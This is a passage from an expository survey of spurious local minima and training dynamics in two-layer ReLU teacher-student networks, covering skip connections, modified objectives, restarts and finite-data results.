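|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320° | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.65 | Lowers the loss |
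| 190° | 1.39 | 1.58 | 1.27 | Lowers the loss |
| 65° | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.11 | Raises the loss |

The loss is about 0.0042, compared with 0.97 for a student that outputs zero. The loss can't be zero because the teacher's output has a crease where the student's has none. Zimmermann and colleagues verified the minimum in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their proof resembles Safran and Shamir's, but it bounds the curvature throughout a tiny box instead of only at the centre.

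Splitting the neuron at 320 or 190 degrees gives a saddle. Splitting the neuron at 65 degrees does not, because the student's output along that neuron's boundary is already too high on average, and separating two copies would raise it further. We can therefore split this neuron any number of times and still have a bad minimum. For example, a student with 100 neurons has a bad minimum with one neuron at 320 degrees, one at 190 and 98 short copies at 65.

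The curvature alone doesn't prove that these points are minima, because the loss stays constant when length moves from one copy to another. To complete the proof, Zimmermann and colleagues take a student near the split point and merge the copies into a single neuron with their total length and their length-weighted average direction. Because the curvature is positive, merging never raises the loss. The merged student has three neurons and is close to the original minimum, so its loss can't be lower than at that minimum.

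This doesn't contradict the results for orthonormal teachers. Three vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another, so the lower bound of k − 1 for the teacher's side doesn't apply here. The theorem of Safran and colleagues also guarantees only that splitting at least one neuron gives a saddle, and here splitting either of two of the three does. The minimum disappears in every split form only if splitting each of its neurons gives a saddle. Safran and colleagues observed this at the orthonormal minima they found, but they haven't proved it for all orthonormal minima.

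The theorem covers inputs in a plane. Calculating the Hessian shows that if we add input dimensions and keep the same weights, the loss also curves upwards when student vectors leave the plane. The minimum therefore probably doesn't depend on having only two dimensions.

There is a route out of these wide minima that never goes uphill. Passing length from one copy to another costs nothing, and once a copy has shrunk to zero, it is idle and can grow in a direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent doesn't take this route, because the gradient is zero all along the flat part. The theorem also gives no probability that training reaches such a minimum in the first place. (A learned linear skip connection removes these minima.)

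Zimmermann and colleagues also show why copies are unavoidable in the plane. At any critical point where all student output weights are positive, the student vectors have at most 2k distinct directions, however many neurons the student has. With a three-neuron teacher, the vectors of a 100-neuron student therefore have at most six distinct directions at such a point.

The proof compares the student's and the teacher's total output on each pair of opposite inputs. Between neighbouring student directions, the difference has to change sign at least twice, or be zero throughout. Student neurons only bend the curve of this difference upwards, so a teacher neuron must bend it back down. Each teacher neuron does so at two opposite angles.

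The limit is exact for every odd k ≥ 3. If the teacher vectors have length 2 and point to the corners of a regular k-sided polygon, a student with vectors of length 1 in these directions and their opposites matches the teacher perfectly.

### Infinitely many neurons

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models using Optimal Transport*, study infinitely wide networks, described by a distribution over weight vectors instead of a list of neurons. Under technical conditions, if the starting distribution covers every direction and gradient flow converges, the limit is a global minimum. The argument resembles the one about idle neurons. At a bad end point, the activation in some direction would correlate with the error. An infinite student always has neurons near that direction, and they would grow, so gradient flow would not stay there.

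A finite student may have no neuron near that direction. The theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of neurons or a training time, and Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of infinite-width results in general. Covering all directions would take far too many neurons in high dimensions. With 100 input dimensions, fewer than one in 10¹⁶ random directions lie within 45 degrees of a given neuron. Full coverage is clearly not necessary, since two extra neurons usually suffice for a teacher with 17 orthonormal neurons.

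The bad minima that Zimmermann and colleagues describe are compatible with this result. They exist at every finite width, but their neurons point in only three directions, and a student that starts with neurons in every direction need not converge to one of these minima.

Another approach to analyzing very wide networks treats them as nearly linear in their weights during training. Safran and colleagues point out that this approach can't explain how gradient descent learns even one ReLU neuron unless the width is exponential in the input dimension.

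### What extra neurons cost

Extra neurons help gradient descent get near a solution but slow its final convergence. At equal width and with an orthonormal teacher, the loss curves upwards in every direction around each global minimum, so gradient descent converges exponentially fast once it is close. Safran and colleagues prove that with any extra neurons, points with negative curvature exist arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which no student vector is zero.

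The slowdown already appears with one teacher neuron and two student neurons. Let the teacher vector v have length 1 and the student vectors be v/2 + δp and v/2 − δp, where p is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The student's output differs from the teacher's only on a thin wedge of inputs, and its loss is about 4δ³/(3π). Gradient flow reduces δ at the rate 2δ²/π, so δ falls roughly as π/(2t) and the loss as 1.6/t³. Reaching a loss of 10⁻¹² takes about 12,000 units of time. A single student neuron needs about 28, because its loss falls like e^(−t) near the teacher.

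Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, prove that this rate is typical. With one teacher neuron and two or more student neurons, gradient descent from a random start reaches the global minimum, but the loss falls only in proportion to 1/t³. Slow convergence might also explain part of the disagreement over 19 neurons in Huang and colleagues' results, if some runs stopped before their loss fell below the threshold for success.

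If the output weights are trainable, extra neurons can also drift towards infinity. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, describe pairs of neurons whose weight vectors become equal while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative. For a smooth activation σ, such a pair can compute

c σ((w + u/c)·x) − (c − 1) σ(w·x)

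As c grows, this approaches σ(w·x) + (u·x) σ′(w·x), a function that two neurons can approximate but generally can't compute exactly with finite weights. If this function fits the data better than any nearby pair of neurons with finite weights, gradient descent keeps increasing c while the loss falls more and more slowly.

These channels run almost parallel to the lines of critical points that Fukumizu and Amari obtained by splitting a neuron, along the parts where λ is less than 0 or greater than 1. Martinelli and colleagues found that gradient-based training often enters the channels in several kinds of regression problem. Such a run looks as if it has stopped at an ordinary flat minimum unless one checks whether the output weights are still growing.

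## Which changes to the network or the training rule help?

A linear skip connection can remove a bad minimum that remains no matter how many neurons are added. It adds a term b·x to the student's output, where b is a trainable vector, so the network gains only d weights. Other options are to change the objective, constrain the weights during training, or rerun gradient descent from a new starting point. The inputs are again standard Gaussian, and the neurons have no biases.

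### What a linear skip does

Every ReLU neuron is the sum of an even part and an odd part:

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

The odd part is linear, so the odd parts of all the student's neurons add up to one linear function, ½(w₁ + … + wₙ)·x. When the inputs are symmetric about the origin, even and odd functions are uncorrelated, and Zimmermann and colleagues use this to split the loss. With all output weights equal to 1, the loss without a skip is

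L = L_abs + ⅛|w₁ + … + wₙ − v₁ − … − vₖ|²

where L_abs is the loss we get by replacing ReLU(z) with |z|/2 in both networks. With a skip, the loss is

L_skip = L_abs + ½|b − ½(v₁ + … + vₖ − w₁ − … − wₙ)|²

With a skip connection, b can correct the sum of the student's weight vectors, so the vectors no longer need to have the right sum and only have to put the creases in the right places. At a local minimum the last term is zero, because otherwise moving b towards its best value would lower the loss. This leaves only L_abs.

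Replacing w with −w doesn't change |w·x|, so a neuron that points the wrong way no longer causes error. At the earlier minima with one flipped neuron, the other neurons tilt to supply the missing linear function x₁, but the skip can now supply it instead. In a wide network, if all the tilts shrink to a fraction f of their size while the skip makes up the difference, the loss falls to about f² of its old value, so these points are no longer minima. At f = 0 the student matches the teacher exactly, with one neuron still flipped.

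The same thing happens with the three-neuron teacher whose bad minimum survives at every width. At that minimum, each student vector points within about 10 degrees of the opposite of a teacher vector. A student with vectors exactly −v₁, −v₂ and −v₃ would produce the right creases but the wrong sum, and its loss without a skip would be 0.134. The vectors at the minimum differ from these in direction and length, which makes the sum almost right. The loss there is 0.0042, and only about 3% of it comes from the error in the sum. With a skip b = v₁ + v₂ + v₃, the student with vectors −v₁, −v₂ and −v₃ has zero loss.

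### When the skip removes every bad minimum

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a local minimum of the population loss with a skip has zero loss under these conditions:

- The teacher's weight vectors lie in one plane, though the inputs may have more dimensions.
- The teacher's output weights are all positive.
- The student has at least as many neurons as the teacher.
- None of the student's output weights is negative at the minimum.

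The teacher may also have its own skip connection. A student with output weights fixed at 1 always meets the last condition. If the output weights are trainable, the theorem does not rule out bad minima where some of them are negative.

Two vectors always lie in a plane, so the theorem covers every two-neuron teacher with positive output weights, at any angle between the vectors. Without a skip, the list of critical points covers only teacher neurons of equal strength and is complete only for angles up to about 127.5 degrees. The theorem doesn't apply to the teachers that Safran and Shamir studied, because they have three or more orthonormal vectors, which can't all lie in a plane. The skip removes the flipped-neuron minima of wide networks, but other bad minima could exist. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds without the plane condition.

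### Why the lines would have to alternate

The proof is by contradiction, starting from a local minimum of L_abs with positive loss. Such a minimum can't include an idle neuron, for much the same reason as in the network without a skip connection. Its student vectors must also lie in the teacher's plane.

This second fact holds more generally. With or without a skip, and in any number of dimensions, every active student neuron at a local minimum with non-negative output weights has a weight vector that is a linear combination of the teacher vectors. To prove this, Zimmermann and colleagues consider two movements, one that stretches the parts of the student vectors outside the teacher's span and one that lengthens the whole vectors. At a local minimum, the curvature along the stretch is zero, which forces the mixed second derivative of the two movements to be zero too. This mixed derivative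 is half the rate at which the student's average squared output grows during the stretch. That rate would be positive if any active vector had a part outside the span, so every active vector must lie within it.

Within the plane, L_abs is the same for w and −w, so we can describe each vector's direction by the line through it. The lines at 0 and 180 degrees are the same, so we can place the lines on a circle by angle. Let F(γ) be the correlation between the student's error, its output minus the teacher's, and the output of a neuron at angle γ. At a critical point, neither lengthening nor turning a student vector changes the loss to first order, so F and its slope are both zero at the angle of every student line.

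Between neighbouring lines, F satisfies

F⁗ + 2F″ + F = 0

The same equation describes a thin elastic ring bent by point forces. Student neurons push the ring outwards at their lines, teacher neurons push it inwards, and the ring is clamped at every student line. Leaving aside cases with coinciding lines or only one student line, the argument runs as follows:

1. If there is no teacher line between two neighbouring student lines, that piece of the ring stays flat. If there is one, the piece bends inwards and F curves downwards at both ends.
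2. Neighbouring pieces share an end, and F has only one curvature there. So either every piece contains a teacher line or none does.
3. If none did, all the forces would point outwards and F would be positive everywhere. But F is zero at the student lines, so every piece must contain a teacher line.
4. Two student neurons can't share a line. F curves downwards there, so turning them apart would lower the loss.

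The n student neurons therefore have n separate lines with a teacher line in every gap, which requires n ≤ k. This rules out bad minima for any student wider than its teacher. At equal width, student and teacher lines could still alternate, but Zimmermann and colleagues show that turning all the student vectors the same way and adjusting their lengths then lowers the loss to second order.

The inequality used in this last step came from an AI-assisted proof search, and they couldn't turn its proof into a readable argument. Lean has checked the inequality, along with their other theorems.

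The theorem describes the loss surface but doesn't prove that training converges, and gradient descent could still spend a long time near saddles. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021) show in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* that once the loss is below a certain threshold, every student neuron converges to a teacher neuron and the loss goes to zero, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of student neurons. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, this result is for the absolute-value activation, which is equivalent to ReLU with a learned linear term. The teacher vectors don't have to lie in a plane, but they must be well separated. There is still no proof that training from a random start gets the loss below the threshold.

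### A finite dataset with a skip

Zimmermann and colleagues prove a weaker result for finite datasets labelled by the teacher. It covers only minima where no point within a fixed distance r has a lower loss. For any r, if the inputs approximate the Gaussian closely enough, every such minimum with non-negative output weights has zero loss. The other conditions are the same as before. With enough independent samples from a Gaussian, or from another distribution that looks the same in every direction and has finite variance, the inputs are this close with high probability.

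The proof takes a limit over increasingly accurate datasets, so it doesn't give a sample size. It needs the fixed distance because a finite dataset could have tiny bad minima that approach a saddle of the population loss as the data improves. Whether such minima occur with a skip connection is an open question.

### Changing the objective

The skip removes one term from a longer expansion of the squared loss. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, derive this expansion for weight vectors of length 1. With output weights of 1, it is

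L = ½ Σⱼ cⱼ² |(v₁^⊗j + … + vₖ^⊗j) − (w₁^⊗j + … + wₙ^⊗j)|²

Here v^⊗j is the array of all products of j coordinates of v, and cⱼ is ReLU's coefficient for the Hermite polynomial of degree j. The j = 1 term compares the sums of the vectors. Since c₁ = ½, it is the ⅛ term that the skip removes. All the higher terms have even degree.

Ge and colleagues first tried keeping only the terms of degree 2 and 4, by giving the student a polynomial activation during training. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent then found randomly generated teachers, but they couldn't prove that it always does. They therefore designed a more complicated objective. For an orthonormal teacher with positive output weights a₁, …, aₖ, it is, up to constant factors,

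G = Σᵢ aᵢ Σ_{j≠l} (vᵢ·wⱼ)²(vᵢ·wₗ)² − μ Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ·wⱼ)⁴ + λ Σⱼ (|wⱼ|² − 1)²

The first term is large when two student vectors overlap with the same teacher vector. By itself, it has bad minima when the largest aᵢ is more than twice the smallest. The second term removes these minima by favouring student vectors that each point along a single teacher vector, and the third keeps the student vectors' lengths close to 1.

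We can estimate G without knowing the teacher's weights. For example, the average of the label times

(w·x)⁴/24 − |w|²(w·x)²/4 + |w|⁴/8

is proportional to the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·w)⁴ over the teacher neurons. A similar polynomial in two student vectors gives the first term.

For suitable μ and λ, every local minimum of G is global and every saddle is strict. At the minima, the student vectors match the teacher vectors except for their order, their signs and a small error in length. Stochastic gradient descent with fresh examples gets within ε of such a minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. With polynomially many examples, the finite-sample version of G has nearly the same landscape.

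This guarantee relies on polynomials specific to Gaussian inputs. It also requires the teacher to have positive output weights and linearly independent weight vectors, so the teacher can't have more neurons than the input has dimensions. Recovering the signs and output weights takes a separate step.

The estimates are also noisy. For 20 orthonormal teacher neurons with output weights of 1, a rough calculation gives a typical error of about 100 times the largest possible signal when the fourth-power sum for a student vector is estimated from one example. Averaging 10,000 examples only reduces the error to the size of that signal.

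### Changing the training rule

Huang and colleagues compared four training rules on an orthonormal teacher with 17 neurons, with 10,000 random starts per setting. The table gives the share of runs that they count as reaching the global minimum. "Did not finish" means the runs hadn't settled within 12 million steps.

| Training rule | 17 student neurons | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
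| Output weights trained too | 13.24% | 67.91% | 99.48% |
| Weight vectors kept at length 1 | 14.12% | 58.35% | Did not finish |
| Weight vectors kept orthonormal | Did not finish | Did not finish | Did not finish |

Training the output weights makes no difference at equal width. A positive output weight only rescales a neuron's output, as does changing the length of its weight vector. The apparent gain with 19 neurons disappears if we use the paper's other figure for ordinary gradient descent, 99.63%.

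Keeping the student vectors at length 1 uses some information about the teacher, whose vectors also have length 1, but the benefit is small and shrinks as the networks get wider. When the student and teacher have the same width, the success rate rises from 86% to 95% with 8 neurons, from 45% to 50% with 12, and from 5.2% to 5.6% with 20.

When the student has more neurons than the teacher, fixing every neuron's length at 1 makes an exact match impossible. A neuron of length 1 has an average output of about 0.40 in any direction, so the average total output of 19 student neurons is about 0.80 higher than that of 17 teacher neurons. The loss is therefore at least 0.318, and the lowest that Huang and colleagues found was about 0.355. Many runs with 19 neurons also slowed down near saddles. For 18 neurons, the 58.35% in the table is the share of runs that ended with a loss below 0.1, though none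 of these runs matched the teacher. Huang and colleagues chose this threshold by looking at the distribution of final losses.

Huang and colleagues argue that requiring orthonormal weights prevents the compensation that creates the bad minima. To offset a flipped neuron's error, the other neurons need to adjust their lengths and their overlaps with one another, which the constraint forbids. The minima found without the constraint do violate it. With six neurons, for example, the flipped neuron has length 0.78 instead of 1. But orthonormal vectors can still compensate approximately. Reflecting all 17 teacher vectors across a suitable hyperplane gives an orthonormal student with one flipped neuron, small tilts in the others and a loss of only 0.015. It is unclear whether there is a local minimum near this point under the constraint.

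Training with orthonormal weights never got close to such a low loss. With 17 neurons, the final losses ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, and no student neuron clearly matched a teacher neuron. With two neurons, an example run reached a loss of about 0.001. Huang and colleagues suggest that student neurons need to become correlated temporarily to match the teacher, and that the constraint prevents this.

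A simpler explanation may be that their particular update rule, rather than orthogonality, causes the failure. The rule removes the part of each gradient that lies in the span of the student's own weight vectors. This keeps the vectors orthonormal, but it also stops them from rotating within their span, which orthonormality would allow. Once the student vectors span the same space as the teacher vectors, the whole gradient lies in that space, so the update is zero however the vectors are arranged. An orthonormal student with the same span and sum as the teacher, but otherwise rotated at random, would have a loss of about 0.17, slightly below the range they observed.

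The comparison covers only networks without biases, so it doesn't test separate learning rates for biases and output weights.

### Starting again

If gradient descent reaches the teacher with some fixed probability, repeating it from new random starts will eventually succeed. *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a network that has a spurious local minimum. The network divides its input into k separate patches and applies the same weight vector w, called a filter, to each, which gives k hidden neurons. Training adjusts both w and the neurons' output weights a = (a₁, …, aₖ). The teacher has the same form, with filter v and output weights a*. Only the direction of w matters, because the network divides the filter by its length.

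Gradient descent turns the student's filter w towards the teacher's filter v when a·a*, the dot product of their output weights, is positive, and away from v when it is negative. Training can therefore end with w pointing exactly opposite v. The student can still partly fit the teacher if its output weights are also reversed in sign, because ReLU(z) and −ReLU(−z) both never decrease as z grows. If the teacher's output weights add up to zero, the student's settle at −0.47 times the teacher's, and the loss is 78% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Because a·a* is negative there, gradient descent undoes any small turn of w back towards v.

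Du and colleagues draw the filter's direction uniformly and the output weights from a small ball around zero. They consider the four starts (w, a), (w, −a), (−w, a) and (−w, −a). In at least one of them, w is less than 90 degrees from v, a·a* is positive, and the output weights are small enough for gradient descent with small steps to reach the teacher. The four starts are equally likely, so a single random start succeeds with probability at least one quarter, and ten independent starts all fail with probability at most 5.6%. If the teacher's output weights nearly cancel, then with high probability another of the four starts leads to the bad minimum.

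In experiments with 5,000 random starts per setting, the success rate depended on the ratio

ρ = (a₁* + … + aₖ*)² / |a*|²

which is 0 when the teacher's output weights cancel and k when they are all equal.

| Patches | ρ = 0 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 9 | ρ = 16 | ρ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 50% | 59% | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 57% | 63% | 75% | 90% |

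The success rate should reach 100% once the bad critical point is no longer a minimum. It is a minimum only if a·a* is negative there, which, by the formula for its output weights, requires ρ to be below about 8.6 for 25 patches, 21 for 64 and 32.5 for 100. The measured rates agree with these limits.

Successful runs have a slow phase followed by a fast one, so restarting during the slow phase can discard a run that would have succeeded. A random filter with many weights starts almost at right angles to the teacher's filter. It turns at a rate proportional to a·a*, which also starts small, so it makes little progress at first. Once a·a* is large and the angle is well below 90 degrees, the squared sine of the angle shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. In a run with 20 patches of 25 numbers each, the loss dropped quickly for about 10 iterations as the sum of the output weights adjusted,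 then fell slowly for about 200 before the fast phase began.

For fully connected networks with an orthonormal teacher, we can estimate how many restarts we would need from the measured success rates. When the student and teacher each have 17 neurons, we need 33 runs for a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. Adding one neuron to the student reduces this to about six runs. When both networks have 20 neurons, we need about 87. With ordinary data, we don't know the lowest possible loss, so we can only keep the best run.

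## What happens with a finite training set and a bias on every neuron?

A finite dataset is bounded, unlike a Gaussian distribution, so a bias can move a neuron's boundary entirely outside the data. The neuron is then either dead, meaning it outputs zero on every data point, or linear, meaning it is active on every data point and outputs w·x + b.

In any given direction, the furthest of 10,000 standard Gaussian inputs typically lies about 3.8 from the origin, so a neuron whose boundary is further out than that is either dead (inactive on every input) or linear (active on every input). A linear neuron still receives a gradient, but training it only changes the linear part of the student's output. If every neuron is dead or linear, the student can do no better than linear regression until some boundary moves back into the data.

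### Turning a linear fit into a local minimum

The teacher ReLU(x − 1) gives the inputs 0, 1 and 2 the labels 0, 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line for these points is x/2 − 1/6. A student with one neuron and a trainable output constant can produce this line as ReLU(x/2 + 5/6) − 1. The neuron is active on all three inputs and stays active after any small change to its weights, so the student's output on the data remains a straight line, and no straight line fits better. The student is therefore at a local minimum with a loss of 1/36, although the teacher's weights give zero loss.

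Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie show in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that nearly every dataset allows this. Their student has biases, trainable output weights and an output constant. The inputs must be distinct, no linear function may fit the labels exactly, and the student needs at least two neurons. The construction has four steps:

1. Find the best linear fit, ȳ(x).
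2. Choose a constant η below all the fitted values.
3. Let the first neuron compute ReLU(α(ȳ(x) − η)) for some α > 0, with output weight 1/α, and set the output constant to η. The student then outputs exactly ȳ(x) on the data.
4. Give every other neuron a zero weight vector, a positive bias and an output weight of zero.

All the neurons are now active on all the data, so the student is at a local minimum for the same reason as in the example. Each value of α gives a different local minimum, so there are infinitely many.

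To prove that these minima are spurious, Yun and colleagues construct a student with lower loss. They sort the inputs by fitted value and split them into a low group and a high group so that the errors in the low group don't add up to zero. Two neurons pointing in opposite directions, with boundaries between the groups, can then lower the output by a small amount γ on one group and raise it by γ on the other. The loss falls if the right group is raised. A longer argument covers datasets that have no such split.

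The theorem holds for every width of two or more, even when the student has more neurons than training examples. At any width, the weights that make every neuron active on all the data fill a region of positive volume, and the student is linear on the data throughout that region. But a wide student is very unlikely to start there. If each neuron independently had a one in four chance of being active on all the data, 20 neurons would all be active with probability about 10⁻¹². The theorem doesn't cover how often training moves into such a region later.

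Biases aren't essential to this kind of minimum. Yun and colleagues also give a dataset with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) and labels 0, 0 and 1. Two neurons without biases fit it exactly, for example as

ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ − 3x₂)

Yet the student also has a local minimum where it outputs ⅓ for every input. The same dataset produces a bad minimum with the sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. An exact fit needs output weights of opposite sign, because a sum of ReLU neurons with positive output weights is convex and can't be 0 at two points and 1 midway between them. The example is therefore not a finite-data version of the earlier two-neuron problem, in which all output weights were 1.

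### Stuck with every boundary inside the data

A student can also get stuck when no neuron is dead or linear. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, constructed early examples with one, two and three ReLU neurons and only five or six data points. This is the dataset for two neurons:

| Input | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
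| Label | 5 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

The student ReLU(−5x + 1) − ReLU(x − 8) − 1 fits all six labels. But there is a local minimum at

ReLU(−3x + 13/3) − ReLU(x − 10) − 3

This student fits the three inputs on the right exactly and fits the three on the left with the best straight line. To reach the perfect fit, the first neuron's boundary would have to move from 1.44 to 0.2, past the input at 1. As long as the boundary stays to the right of that input, the neuron is active on all three left-hand inputs, and the line fitted to them is already the best one.

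Świrszcz and colleagues also found ten points in the plane that trap a classifier with two sigmoid neurons, so training can get stuck without the flat half of ReLU. Finding them was hard because gradient descent kept escaping in early attempts. They eventually fixed the weights and ran gradient descent on the data points until those weights became a critical point.

### More neurons than training examples

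Very wide students can fit any finite dataset under mild conditions. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) study a student without biases whose hidden weights are initialized from a standard Gaussian. Its output weights are random signs divided by the square root of the width, and they stay fixed during training. The m inputs have length 1, and no two are parallel.

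The proof follows the student's outputs instead of its weights. If uᵢ is the output on input xᵢ and yᵢ is the label, gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = Hᵢ₁(y₁ − u₁) + … + Hᵢₘ(yₘ − uₘ)

where Hᵢⱼ is xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of neurons that are active on both inputs. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some positive number, all the errors shrink exponentially. In a wide enough student, each neuron has to move only a little to change the output by the required amount. Few neurons then change which inputs they are active on, so H stays close to its starting value. That value has a positive smallest eigenvalue because no two inputs are parallel.

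The required width is of order m⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H for an infinitely wide student and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For m = 100 training examples, m⁶ alone is 10¹². Du and colleagues used simple probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce this width.

This result is compatible with bad minima at every width. The neurons of a randomly initialized wide student are active on many different sets of inputs and hardly move during training, so the student doesn't come near the region where all of them are linear.

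Zero training loss doesn't mean that the student has recovered the teacher. The guarantee holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, so it doesn't require a teacher. In the three-point example, ReLU(2x − 3) fits the labels as well as ReLU(x − 1), but outputs 3 instead of 2 at x = 3. The neurons in these very wide students also barely turn, so they don't line up with the teacher's. Du and colleagues say that they aren't trying to recover an underlying network.

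### Boundaries that never reach the data

If the student has a single input x and all its biases start at zero, every boundary starts at x = 0, and its initial output is two straight lines that meet there. The student can learn a curve on either side only if some boundaries move out among the data.

Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, prove that for many datasets they don't. The student keeps a straight line on each side of zero and converges to two separate linear regressions. For a fixed dataset, the main conditions are:

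- No input is exactly zero, and each side has at least two different inputs.
- The best straight line on each side passes through the origin.
- The step size is at most a constant divided by the student's width.

One example has inputs −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 with labels −1, 2, −1, 1, −2 and 1. The best-fitting line on each side of the origin is zero everywhere, which gives a loss of 1. A student with six neurons could fit all the labels, but with high probability gradient descent never brings the loss below 1. Extra neurons make this failure more likely, because the chance that any neuron's boundary reaches an input falls almost as fast as one over the square root of the width. Simulations with 10,000 repetitions showed this rate even in small networks.

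The cause is that wide networks learn the slopes of the two lines faster than the intercepts. The output weights together adjust the slopes, and they do so faster as width increases. The intercepts depend on the hidden biases and the single output constant, which don't learn faster with width. If the best lines pass through the origin, only the slopes need to change. Once the slopes are right, the errors on each side average to zero and don't correlate with x, so the gradients for the hidden weights and biases vanish before the boundaries have moved much.

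If all the labels shift up or down, the intercepts have to change too, which makes boundaries more likely to cross inputs in wide networks. More data doesn't help if the distribution meets similar conditions. When Holzmüller and Steinwart let the dataset and the student grow together, with the width growing more slowly than the number of examples, the probability of ending at the two-line fit approaches 1.

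These theorems cover inputs on a line through the origin, even if that line lies in a higher-dimensional space. In an experiment with 33 points arranged along 11 rays in the plane, boundaries reached inputs more often than in one dimension, but this happened less often as the student got wider. Even when a boundary reached an input, the loss often stayed above that of the best straight-line fit on each ray.

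Inputs on a line through the origin are parallel, so the guarantee for very wide students doesn't apply to them. Starting the biases at random values has the same effect as adding a constant coordinate to every input, which makes distinct inputs no longer parallel. A wide enough student then has boundaries throughout the data from the start. Holzmüller and Steinwart also cite several later papers that require less width than Du and colleagues.

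### When more data prevents an exact fit

With more data, a wide student can also stop fitting its training set, and this can improve its predictions. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider labels of the form β*·x plus random noise. The student has no biases, and gradient flow trains both layers from small initial weights.

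As in the two-neuron case, small neurons turn much faster than they grow. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the average of label times input over the examples that activate it, and one with a negative output weight turns away from that average. With few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones activate the neuron, so neurons can settle in many different directions. For m orthogonal inputs, the number of possible directions grows like 2ᵐ.

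With many examples, the average is close to its expected value. If the target is linear and the inputs are symmetric about the origin, that value is the same for every neuron. All neurons with positive output weights therefore turn in one direction, and the others turn in the opposite direction. From then on, the student behaves like a network with two neurons, which can't fit thousands of noisy labels.

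Boursier and Flammarion prove that for at least order d³ log d examples, training then converges to

ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x)

Here β₊ is the least-squares estimate from the examples with β*·x positive, and β₋ is the estimate from those with β*·x negative. They are nearly equal, so the student is nearly linear. This holds with high probability for any large number of neurons, even when there are far more neurons than examples. The result requires that no inputs lie near the plane where β*·x = 0, and that each output weight start at least twice as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector.

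Their experiments dropped both of these requirements. They trained 10,000 neurons on standard Gaussian inputs in five dimensions and found a threshold at about 3,000 examples. Below it, the student fitted every label, noise included, and did much worse on new data than linear regression. Above it, the training loss stayed slightly below that of linear regression, and the loss on new data was close to the noise level. The share of neurons closely aligned with the regression direction or its opposite was 31% with 500 examples and 91% with 5,000.

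On both sides of the threshold, the student had more neurons than training examples. It was still far narrower than Du and colleagues require, and its small initial weights let the neurons turn far from their starting directions. Above the threshold, training ends at a spurious critical point of the training loss, but reducing that loss further here would mean fitting the noise.

### Some teachers are much harder than others

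Sandbrink and colleagues return to noise-free teachers and ask how often a student of equal width finds them. Both networks have a bias on every neuron and an output constant, and the output weights are trainable. The students train on 10,000 standard Gaussian inputs. The teachers come from three distributions:

- Maximally dissimilar teachers have weight vectors spread as evenly as possible over all directions. Half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1, and the biases vary between −⅔ and ⅔.
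- Standard teachers have random Gaussian weight vectors, zero biases and output weights of random sign.
- Minimally dissimilar teachers have all their weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction. The output weights are all +1, and the biases are evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5.

For each setting, they drew ten teachers and trained students from 50 random starts per teacher. Training followed gradient flow, then switched to a second-order method to locate the end point precisely. For four-neuron teachers in two dimensions, there was a wide gap between the final losses below the success threshold of 10⁻¹⁸ and those above it.

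They varied the number of teacher neurons with two input dimensions, and the number of dimensions with four teacher neurons. The table gives the share of completed runs that succeeded:

| Teacher neurons | Input dimensions | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 16 | 2 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
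| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 | 16 | 73% | 63% | 48% |

The rows with 16 neurons or 16 dimensions are less reliable. With 16 neurons, only about a fifth of the runs produced a result within the time limit, and with 16 dimensions, a third produced none. The appendix also lists 1,500 runs per setting, although ten teachers with 50 starts each would give 500. The order of the three distributions is the same everywhere except in the row with 16 neurons, and it stays the same with other activations. For four neurons in two dimensions, the success rates are 80%, 30% and 9% with softplus, and 82%, 67% and 38% with tanh.

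### How the failed students got stuck

Sandbrink and colleagues call a neuron out of bounds if all the data lie on one side of its boundary, so that it is dead or linear. They classify failed runs by whether they end in out-of-bounds minima, which have at least one such neuron, or interior minima, where every neuron's boundary separates some inputs. The two-neuron example of Świrszcz and colleagues is an interior minimum.

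Of the three teacher distributions, the maximally dissimilar one produced students with the fewest neurons out of bounds, and their failures included more interior minima. The distributions differ in both directions and signs, so Sandbrink and colleagues also tested spread-out teachers with equal signs and clustered teachers with mixed signs. Both were only slightly easier to learn than the minimally dissimilar teachers. Equal signs mostly led to out-of-bounds minima and mixed signs to interior ones, whatever the directions. A teacher therefore needs both varied directions and mixed signs to be easy to learn.

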